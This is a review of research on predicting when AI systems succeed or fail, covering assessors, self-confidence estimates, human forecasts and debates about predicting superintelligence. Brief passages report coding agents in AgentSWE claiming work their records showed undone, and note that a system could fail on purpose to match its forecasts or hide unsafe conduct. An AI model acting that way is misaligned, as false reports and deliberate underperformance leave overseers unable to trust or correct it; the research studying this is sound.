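*Input features* are the facts that the predictor receives about the instance, the system and the user. They can differ from the base system's input. For example, a language model that reformats dates receives only the text, but its assessor might also be given information about how noisy the text is, how large the model is, and whether more powerful models failed on similar items.

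A prediction is *anticipative* if it comes before the base system runs and *reactive* if the predictor has already seen the output $o$. A reactive predictor estimates $\hat p(V\mid\langle i,o,s,u\rangle)$. In content moderation, an anticipative filter blocks a prompt that is likely to lead to an offensive answer, whereas a reactive filter screens the answer before the user sees it. Reactive prediction is easier, but the provider has to pay to generate the answer first, and the prediction can come too late. If an AI agent has permission to delete files, for example, its owner needs the warning before the agent starts.

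*Granularity* is a prediction's level of detail. A fleet owner might want to know whether one journey will be safe or how many accidents to expect this month. The owner can answer both questions with forecasts for single journeys, by searching them for the most dangerous journey or averaging them, but cannot identify that journey from a monthly average. A small test may also contain no rare events, and extrapolating its average would then suggest that they never happen.

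The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead the outcome lies. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues use "forecasting" only for long horizons, to distinguish predicting whether one output will be good for a user from predicting whether months of use will be. A chatbot could answer every request correctly and still leave the user dependent on it. A long event can also be treated as a series of steps. For example, a car journey can count as one event with one outcome, or as a series of decisions, with the passengers updating their forecast after each one.

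The last aspect, *hypotheticality*, is whether the prediction concerns a system that does not exist yet or that nobody has observed. A company cannot test its next language model before paying to train it, so it extrapolates from earlier models, often with scaling laws. Similar predictions can help choose the settings of an existing model. For example, if five seconds of reasoning will probably produce a good answer, a user has little reason to pay for 100 seconds.

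### People, the base system and external models

People already predict AI systems informally when they avoid requests that they expect to go badly or discard answers that look wrong. Users often know things that no other predictor does, such as what they need the answer for and which mistakes would matter. People can also make predictions at any time, even years ahead, as experts do in surveys about the future of AI. Zhou and colleagues think that prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, deserve more attention. The main drawback of human prediction is the time it takes, which makes it impractical for people to check every prompt that a popular chatbot receives. People's interests can also distort their forecasts, for example if a manager has already recommended the system to the company.

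The base system can estimate its own chance of success, and the computation required depends on the method. Zhou and colleagues mainly discuss the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. These are available only once the model is running, and they concern the next fragment rather than the whole task. Other methods estimate success on the whole task before the model starts its answer. *RPRA* (2026) asked models to predict how another model would grade their answers, although small models did no better than guessing. A probe can also give its estimate once the model has processed the question.

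In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found little sign that a system has information about itself that outsiders lack. They trained two language models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly, without showing them Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time.

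Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide a model's private information. Models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe that predicts one model's success can usually predict another's. The three models in their main experiment succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The researchers therefore trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a probe of the model's own activity did about 5% better than the best probe of another model, but on mathematics it had no advantage.

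A likely explanation is that the ability to recall a particular fact varies from model to model, while any model that reads a mathematics problem can see much of what makes it hard. On most questions, a model's private information gives it only a small advantage over an outside predictor, and that information matters most when similar models disagree.

Self-estimates are especially open to distortion because the system has to both perform well and predict its performance. A system rewarded only for accurate forecasts could get a perfect score by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. Zhou and colleagues also worry about feedback between a system and its user, which they connect with deception and manipulation. In *AgentSWE* (2026), some coding agents asked to build other AI agents claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise. This shows that a system can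 have the relevant information and still report the wrong result, though it does not prove that incentives were to blame.

Some *external models*, such as assessors, learn directly from past results, often those of many systems. Others compare what an instance demands with what a system can do, for example tonight's visibility with the lowest visibility in which a car drives reliably. Most of the work is at the start, in collecting and labelling the results of many individual cases. After that, a small assessor can reject unsuitable requests without running the expensive base system. The assessor isn't predicting its own performance, but the company that builds it might also sell the base system and prefer optimistic forecasts.

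An external model does not have to be trained for the job. A user can simply ask a second language model how likely the first one is to be right. Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of predicting whether Llama3.1-8B had answered exam questions correctly:

| Predictor | AUROC (higher is better) | Expected calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.833 | 0.161 |
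| Qwen3-32B, prompted with five similar past cases | 0.862 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the records of eight models | 0.890 | 0.023 |

Prompting alone ranks the answers fairly well, but its probabilities are much less accurate than those of the smaller, trained model. Past cases help even when they appear only in the prompt. However, all three predictors saw Llama's answers, so they were reactive. When a strong model can produce the correct answer itself, its task is closer to grading Llama's answer than to predicting whether Llama will succeed.

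### Predicting a more intelligent system

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that people can predict highly capable systems at all. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart. This contradicts the definition, so no person can predict a superintelligence's decisions.

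The proof applies best to people who predict without help. Someone with a copy of the program could run it to see what it would do, without being any more intelligent. But this would be little use as a warning if the run itself could do harm. The argument also fails in very simple settings. In noughts and crosses, a person can learn to play perfectly, so no machine can surprise that person with a better strategy. Yampolskiy does not rule out statistical forecasts that do better than chance.

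He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will show a particular behaviour. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) answers a similar argument by other researchers. It argues that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers need to understand only the program in front of them. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. The response accepts that a particular program may be too complicated to predict in practice.

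The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an older reply to the claim about superior intelligence in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. In another example, a weak chess player would guess the same next move for the champion Garry Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, but would expect Kasparov to beat that grandmaster.

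*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes this more precise with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Suppose someone assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. That person would make the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but very different forecasts of who will win. A surprising move by Deep Blue is a bad sign for its opponent, because it probably relies on something the opponent missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake. The person expects Deep Blue to win because they know that it chooses its moves in order to win and that it is good at this.

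Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty". But he still objects that a goal can be reached in infinitely many ways, most of them unsafe. For example, a passenger who knows only that a car will get to the airport does not know whether it will drive along the pavement on the way. The agenda deals with this by predicting *safe* arrival, which includes side effects in the definition of validity. However, this only covers side effects that people have thought of and can detect.

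The airport example also depends on the passenger knowing that the driver, his friend, wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Developers may not know an AI system's goals so well. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that smarter systems will more predictably bring about whatever outcome they are aiming for. That is reassuring only if the outcome is good. An assessor doesn't need to know the system's goals, because it learns from past results. But it does need comparable past cases, and there are few of these for a system far more capable than its predecessors.

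Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict the outcome if the system only sometimes achieves that goal. When two players are equally good, the winner is as hard to predict as the moves. The six imaginary cars are all trying to reach their destinations, but each fails on more than a third of its journeys, and knowing their goal does not help a passenger decide which car to take in the fog.

The comparison with chess is weakest when people cannot judge the result. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but even experts may disagree about a long legal opinion, and the effects of medical advice may take years to appear. If people cannot tell whether a result was valid, they cannot check a forecast of its validity. An assessor trained on mistaken judgements will learn to predict those judgements, and may be most confident about errors that the judges always miss.

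### An example: fixing a software bug

Suppose a programmer is deciding whether to let an AI assistant fix a bug. The prediction they need depends on the decision, so the table classifies three decisions that might arise.

| | Should the assistant try? | Should the programmer accept its fix? | Should the company pay for the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A correct fix | A correct fix | Working hours saved |
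| Input features | Bug report, code, the assistant's record | The same, plus the proposed fix and test results | Records of earlier versions, the company's usual bugs |
| Timing | Anticipative | Reactive | Anticipative |
| Granularity | One bug | One bug | All bugs |
| Horizon | Minutes or hours | Almost none, or months if faults appear later | Six months |
| Does the system exist? | Yes | Yes | No |
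| Suitable predictor | A trained assessor | The programmer, perhaps with a second model | Trends from earlier versions, expert judgement |

For the first decision, the programmer has to be careful about which input features to use. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that features of the correct fix, the surrounding code and the bug report can predict whether agents succeed. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) also uses the correct fix and the test cases, as well as which language model is used and its *scaffold*, the software that lets the model use tools. This information is available for old bugs that people have already repaired, but a new bug has no correct fix yet, so the programmer may not be able to predict success as well as these studies suggest.

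Forecasts can also come while the assistant is working, and the division into anticipative and reactive does not really capture these. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, an AI agent estimated a 72% chance of success before any coding, and another agent raised the estimate to 78% partway through. Such agents tend to be overconfident, but even with an accurate warning, the programmer would not know what to do next. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes separating the possible causes by running several models repeatedly on the same bugs. If the bug is too hard, the programmer should stop; if the model is too weak, a different one may help; and if the run was unlucky, it makes sense to try again.

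The programmer can run tests to judge validity here, but a wrong fix can pass if the tests are incomplete. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) points out this problem in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software problems. Suppose an assessor correctly gives a group of fixes an 80% chance of passing, but one in eight of the fixes that pass is faulty. The chance of a correct fix is then at most 70% if every correct fix passes. The assessor would still look perfectly calibrated, even if the programmer collected many more results from the same tests.

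## Can people and AI systems foresee the systems' errors?

A programmer who wants to know whether an AI assistant can fix a bug could guess or ask the assistant. Both take little effort, and neither requires the log of past results that an assessor learns from. Researchers have tested both kinds of forecast, mostly on short questions with known answers.

### Human difficulty as a guide

One natural way to guess whether an AI system will answer a question correctly is to consider how hard the question would be for a person. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined this with 32 language models from 2020 to 2023, drawn from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM models. The models answered five kinds of question: additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography questions about nearby cities, science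 questions, and practical tasks such as rearranging a conference timetable. Each question came in 15 wordings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total.

To compare difficulty across subjects, the researchers looked for a simple property of each kind of question that matched how hard people expected it to be, such as the number of carried digits in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. They used an online survey to convert these properties into the percentage of people expected to fail. On this scale, 24427 + 7120 has a difficulty of 35, and a sum of two numbers with 20 or more digits is at about 99.

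The models' success rates almost always fell as difficulty rose, but the models also made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% success on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Users could therefore tell where errors were more common, but could rarely find a range of difficulty without any.

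Another warning sign became rarer over the same period. Early models often gave no usable answer because they refused or strayed from the subject. After developers trained models to follow instructions, plausible wrong answers largely replaced these *avoidant* ones, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Models also did not reliably avoid the hardest questions more often than easier ones. The researchers suspect that developers encouraged the shift away from avoidance by pursuing higher benchmark scores and penalising answers that hedged.

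In a second survey, people marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They could recognise hard questions but still often accepted wrong answers to them. They judged answers well only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. The researchers concluded that relying on human oversight is a hazard wherever the truth is critical.

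In the first survey, people judged how hard questions were for humans, and in the second they checked finished answers. The study therefore shows that difficulty is useful information and that people use it too little when checking answers. It does not show how well people would predict a model's success beforehand, because neither survey asked them to.

The correlations with difficulty also describe groups of questions, because the researchers sorted the questions into 30 bins and compared each bin's difficulty with its success rate. This averages out much of the uncertainty about a single question. The researchers acknowledge that most of their participants were not experts and that they left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Leading models now do both, so the error rates are best read as describing earlier models.

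### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked people to forecast ChatGPT's performance. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schoolchildren, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, with about the same success rate on easy and hard ones. Then 911 people each attempted ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They received a small payment for accurate estimates.

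People's forecasts of ChatGPT's accuracy fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to around 65% on the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection*, because people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI.

In the agenda paper, Zhou and colleagues put the average Brier score of these forecasts at about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Someone who answered 50% every time would also score 0.25. The participants would have done better to ignore the individual problems and always answer 82%, ChatGPT's average score, which gives a Brier score of $0.82 \times 0.18$, or about 0.15. They were not too optimistic overall, since their average forecast was 80%. They did poorly because they raised and lowered their forecasts according to a feature that had almost nothing to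 do with ChatGPT's results.

A separate group of 222 people did much better at forecasting whether a randomly chosen person would solve the problems. Their forecasts explained 39% of the variation in human results, compared with 0.2% for forecasts of ChatGPT's results. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because each human result was the share of people who solved a problem, which is less noisy than a single right or wrong answer from ChatGPT.

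These results seem to contradict the finding that difficulty predicts models' errors, for two reasons. The first is the choice of questions, since additions of up to 100 digits cover a far wider range of difficulty than a school test. The second is that difficulty can clearly affect average success rates while explaining little of the variation in individual answers. On the same 414 problems, the success rate of Google's Bard chatbot fell by about three percentage points for every ten-point rise in difficulty, or more than 25 points from the easiest problems to the hardest. Yet difficulty explained only 2.3% of the variation in Bard's individual answers, and 0.9% for GPT-4, which solved nearly all the problems. If people made similar forecasts for a model this strong, their forecast of 65% on the hardest problems would be even further from the truth.

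Projection also affects what people learn from an AI system's answers. Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then asked them to revise their forecast for another. A success raised their forecasts more if the problem was hard for humans, by about 13 percentage points for an 80-point difference in difficulty. A failure lowered their forecasts more if the problem was easy, though this effect was smaller. Both reactions make sense when judging a pupil, whose successes on hard problems are good evidence of general ability, but they are misleading for a system whose errors have little to do with how hard humans find a problem.

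To see whether experience would correct this, the two economists let 117 people delegate 60 problems, one at a time, to an AI system or a human, and showed them the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Over ten problems of each kind, this would average 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 from the AI alone and 10.1 from humans alone.

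When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up delegating every task to it, and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", these figures were 15% and 73%. Most participants in both groups found the right mix of tasks to delegate, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they summarize this work as showing that people either hand every task to the AI or refuse to delegate anything. Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model, in which users think of ability as a single quantity, predicts that all-or-nothing choice.

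A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, tested whether people make a similar mistake. Dewey matches each query to a prepared question and shows the answer its human editors have approved. Most of its answers are useful, but a wrong match can produce a bizarre one. Around 900 parents and prospective parents saw three good answers followed by two useless ones. For half of them, the useless answers were close to the subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other half saw answers that were equally useless but stranger. This second group lost much more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of the first group. People thus treated the strangeness of an error as evidence of how often errors occur.

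### Generalising from a few answers

People decide where to use a chatbot partly based on the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising in this way. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered another question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects ranging from law to mathematics.

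For most random pairs of questions, the second answer did not change people's minds. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would, and used it to choose a growing share of the questions as the survey went on. The model became good at finding such pairs, so people's generalisations evidently follow a pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people extend a result from mathematics to physics, but not to literature, because they think of ability in the first two subjects as related.

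In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A person with this belief will struggle to predict the performance of a system that is excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

Vafa and colleagues show how such beliefs can make a better model worse in practice. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $h(x\mid f)$ be the probability that people use the model for that question. The model's success rate in use is

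$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x)$$

A model that answers every question at least as well as its rival can still score lower on this measure, because the questions people ask, represented by $h$, depend on the model. This can't happen on an ordinary benchmark, where the questions are fixed in advance. In one example, a model can do only arithmetic, and its users realise this, so they ask it only arithmetic questions. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which users don't expect. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, its success rate is 67%, compared with 100% for the arithmetic model.

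The second model still gives more correct answers in total. Suppose users ask one question of each kind that they trust a model with, and each correct answer adds 1 point while each error subtracts $c$ points. The arithmetic model then scores 1 and the second model scores $2-c$, so the second model does worse only if an error loses more than a correct answer gains. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did more harm, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions that people would choose for them. The researchers got this result by combining the models' answers with a statistical model of people's beliefs, and did not observe people using the chatbots at work.

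In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini turned the same problem into a public game, the GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge. Players see a series of prompts, estimate how likely GPT-4 is to solve each one, and receive a log-loss score. A few confident mistakes can give a player a worse score than answering 50% every time. The game shows how hard forecasting can be, but because Carlini chose the prompts and the players chose to take part, their scores may differ from those of ordinary users forecasting success on their own requests.

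### Confidence before and after answering

An AI system can estimate its chance of success before or after it answers. Kadavath and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied both kinds of estimate in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked models to estimate the probability that an answer they had proposed was true, and trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The estimates made before answering also worked fairly well, but were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

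OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after its initial training on text, but much less so after additional training that included human feedback. In the reliability study, Zhou and colleagues give this loss of calibration as one reason why how hard people find a task could be a useful alternative predictor. Users of commercial models often cannot see the probabilities, so researchers increasingly ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

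Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT 5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, attempt 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other aspects. Three of the six concerned competence: how much effort the task took, how well the model understood it, and how able the model was to do it. The other three, such as how pleasant the task was, came from research on human emotion.

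Ratings of effort and ability usually separated successes from failures better than confidence did. With the best single rating for each model, the AUROC was on average 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points higher than with confidence alone, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the researchers chose each model's best rating after seeing the results. But effort was the best rating often enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and it was also the least overoptimistic. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks. On factual recall, ability and confidence were better guides, presumably because remembering a fact correctly takes no more effort than remembering it wrongly.

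A plain average of all seven ratings did worse than confidence alone, but a statistical model trained to weight them raised AUROC by 5 to 17 points. Training such a model requires a record of past successes and failures, as training an assessor does.

These ratings came after the answers. To test the value of reflecting beforehand, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline hard questions. In some versions, a model first had to consider its confidence, likely effort or ability. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

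| Model | Must answer everything | May decline | Considers confidence first | Considers effort first | Considers confidence, effort and ability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
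| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

The researchers describe the gains from reflection as substantial for all models, but only Claude and DeepSeek improved much. Even with reflection, Claude was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. The percentages also don't account for how many questions a model declined, so a model could score highly by answering very few.

Gemini declined hardly any of the questions that it would have got wrong. Yet when Gemini and the open models rated themselves on effort or ability beforehand, their ratings helped to distinguish the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The models just didn't use this information when declining questions. In such cases, a developer could set a threshold on the ratings for declining questions, instead of leaving the decision to the model.

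Late estimates are not always better than early ones, as Kaddour and colleagues found with their coding agents. Once a model has produced a solution, it may be biased towards judging it correct. *Beyond Confidence* does not show whether early or late estimates are better, because it used the late ratings to rank answers and the early reflection mainly to decide whether to answer.

### Predicting a judge's verdict

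In *RPRA*, researchers at Meta and several universities tested early estimates more directly by asking eleven models to predict, in a single word, whether another language model would grade their answer as "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions covered medical diagnosis, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university-level exams. Reasoning models were often the best forecasters, but accuracy varied widely across datasets.

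The researchers tried two remedies. They put a "report card" in the prompt, describing each dataset and giving the model's most common grade on it. Separately, they trained four small models on past grades. The table shows the average change in the accuracy of the models' predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much the report card's effect varied.

| Model | Report card, average | Report card, range over five datasets | Training, average |
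|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −0.10 | −0.43 to +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.55 | +0.12 to +0.91 | +0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.07 | −0.12 to +0.35 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | −0.22 to +0.22 | +0.07 |

The average gains of up to 55% and 52% in the paper's abstract both come from one model, Llama 3.2 1B. The gain of 0.91 was on competition mathematics, where small models nearly always fail. A model whose report card rates it "bad" at such problems can score well by predicting "bad" every time, without distinguishing one problem from another. The comparison is also rough because the unaided and assisted predictions concerned different questions. The mathematics set contains only 30 problems, and the researchers tested the remedies on about a quarter of them.

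The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the eleven forecasters. Its predictions of its own grades improved by 0.37 on average with a report card, so being the judge was evidently not enough to foresee the grades. A report card may still be useful for routing requests, since a phone could send all competition mathematics to a larger model, but a simple table of success rates by subject might work just as well for this.

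### Are self-estimates less versatile?

In the agenda paper, Zhou and colleagues call self-estimation "generally less versatile" than a separate predictor. One of their reasons is that such estimates concern only the next word fragment or action. This does not apply to models that rate their chances on the whole task in advance, as in *RPRA*. Some of these ratings are informative, though often badly calibrated.

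Their argument about compute has weakened for the same reason. A model can give a one-word forecast after reading the question, without writing the answer. A small assessor still uses less compute than a large model, and a report card gives the model more text to read.

Another objection is that researchers have usually tested self-estimates only of performance, though the same methods could cover other outcomes. In *RPRA*, a model predicts the grade a judge would give, and a developer could rewrite the judge's instructions to grade something other than performance. However, a model might not predict its own unsafe conduct honestly, because its training might have discouraged such an admission.

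Zhou and colleagues' strongest reason for using an outside predictor is that it can learn from the records of many systems, while a system has access only to its own training data. Xiao and colleagues found that one model could predict another's success as well as its own, which supports this argument. The report card also supports the argument, since it helped Llama 3.2 1B by giving it outside information.

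None of this makes self-estimates less accurate. In the agenda's GPT-3 example, they were slightly better than the assessor's estimates. Developers can also use both, because an assessor can take a model's self-ratings as input. In the trained combinations in *Beyond Confidence*, for example, a separate predictor learns from past results how much weight to give each of the model's self-ratings.

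## How well do trained assessors predict success on single tasks?

An assessor learns from a record of what a base system got right and wrong. To build one, researchers run the system on many instances and keep every result instead of only the average. They describe each instance by *features* that can be known before the system runs, such as the length of a question. A standard machine-learning method can then find the combinations of features that go with success. The researchers test the assessor on results that they kept out of its training.

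The simplest suitable method is a *decision tree*, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains a digit. Its forecast for a new case is the share of successes among the past cases that were sorted into the same group. A *random forest* averages the forecasts of many trees, often a hundred, each trained on a slightly different sample of the data. Trees can pick up combined effects, for example that fog matters only on winding roads.

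It is easy to test an assessor badly. If ten systems answer the same question and some of those answers are in the training data, an assessor can do well on the rest just by having learned that the question is hard. Its score also depends heavily on what researchers hold out of the training data, because success is easier to predict on a new question from a familiar exam than on a question from an exam the assessor has never seen.

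### Two assessors from 2022

Burnell and colleagues built an early assessor from results of the Animal-AI competition. They used 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, where an agent only has to reach a reward in an open arena. They described each task by the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. Each feature alone correlated only weakly with success, between −0.13 and −0.20. The researchers fitted a decision tree to three quarters of the results and tested it on the rest.

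| Basis of the forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Average success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| Agent's identity and three task features | 0.154 |
| Agent's identity and all recorded task features | 0.148 |

Most of the improvement over the overall average came from knowing which agent was competing. Adding the three task features reduced the remaining loss by about an eighth. The error rates in the same study show a larger improvement, from 33.6% with each agent's average to 20.6% with the assessor. But the forecasts based on averages seem to have been random guesses, with success predicted as often as the agent usually succeeded. Always predicting each agent's more common result would have produced fewer errors than guessing this way, so the Brier score is the fairer comparison.

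The last row of the table includes features that should not matter, such as the colour of the reward and which side it was on. They improved the predictions slightly, perhaps because some agents had odd weaknesses. Sparklemotion, for example, did fairly well with rewards on its left and badly with rewards on its right.

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, applied the idea to language models doing data wrangling, such as rewriting dates in a single format. The user shows the model up to ten worked examples, and the model completes the next one. The researchers had about 232,000 results from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and 22 models from Google. The assessor's inputs included 54 yes-or-no facts about each piece of text, such as whether it contained an "@" or started with a digit, as well as the number of worked examples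 and the model's size and type. To stop the assessor from memorizing hard questions, the researchers kept all versions of a question together, in either the training set or the test set.

On the GPT-3 results, the assessor was slightly worse than the models' own confidence, which the researchers took from the probability that a model gave to its output:

| | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
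|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 0.916 | 0.135 |
| GPT-3's self-estimates | 0.929 | 0.110 |

About three quarters of the gap in Brier score came from poor calibration. This is the easier fault to fix, because a standard correction can map an assessor's stated probabilities onto the frequencies observed in past data. The assessor separated successes from failures nearly as well as GPT-3's own confidence did, and slightly better by one measure for the smallest GPT-3 model. It makes a forecast with about 1,400 simple comparisons and without running GPT-3, whereas the largest GPT-3 model has to use its 175 billion parameters to produce its confidence.

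Part of the high AUROC probably reflects the number of worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose steeply with more examples, so an assessor or a user could predict success fairly well just by recognising prompts with very few. The comparison with self-estimates is still fair, because GPT-3 was given the same prompts.

### Rejecting hopeless cases

The researchers then used the assessor to decide which cases not to send to GPT-3, rejecting every case with a predicted chance of success below 1%.

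| | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Kept | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
| All cases | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

The rule raises GPT-3's accuracy from 55.2% (13,707 of 24,825 cases) to 69.2% (13,481 of the 19,485 cases that remain). It avoids 46% of the failures and about a fifth of the computation, and it loses 1.6% of the correct answers (the paper reports about 1.5%).

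Accuracy rises because the rule removes cases that GPT-3 almost always gets wrong, not because GPT-3 has improved. Someone still has to deal with those cases in another way. The rule saves money, but nearly a third of the remaining answers are wrong, so they still can't be trusted. The table also shows that the assessor is poorly calibrated. It gave every rejected case less than a 1% chance of success, but GPT-3 got 4.2% of them right.

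The best threshold for the chance of success $p$ depends on the value of a correct answer $v$, the price of a query $c$ and the harm done by a wrong answer $h$. If a wrong answer does no harm, a query is worthwhile when $pv > c$, so a threshold of 1% is right when a correct answer is worth a hundred times the price of a query. If a wrong answer does harm, the condition becomes $pv > c + (1-p)h$. In a spreadsheet where an unnoticed error does as much harm as a correct entry does good, the threshold would be at least 50%.

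### General scales for any question

The features in these two studies work for only one kind of task. Whether a text contains an "@" helps predict success at reformatting email addresses but is irrelevant to a chemistry problem. An assessor for a general-purpose chatbot needs features that apply to any question.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed 18 scales for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Each scale measures how much of something a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high).

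| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language | Attention and search; understanding text; expressing ideas; forming concepts; picking out relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; natural sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
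| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

A nineteenth feature, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. This matters because a model can pick the right option without knowing the answer. Volume accounts for questions that test designers make harder by combining many easy steps. Ten simple additions in one question create more chances for error, but each requires the same level of mathematics.

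The researchers wanted the levels to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question at each step up. For knowledge, the levels correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and postgraduate study. A written guide for each scale describes every level and gives three examples of it.

Psychologists usually find such dimensions in the data using factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The *ADELE technical blog*, on Zhou's website, argues that this technique needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that both are much harder to get for AI than for people. For example, one earlier study found three underlying abilities in language models, and another, within a few months of it, found only one. Zhou and colleagues think this is most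 likely because the two studies tested different models. If the scales are fixed in advance, adding a new model does not change the results for the old ones.

People would take too long to rate every question, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o. It read each question with the guide to one scale, reasoned in writing and gave a level. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated 50 questions on each scale and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. But all five had co-written the paper, and outsiders might agree less with GPT-4o.

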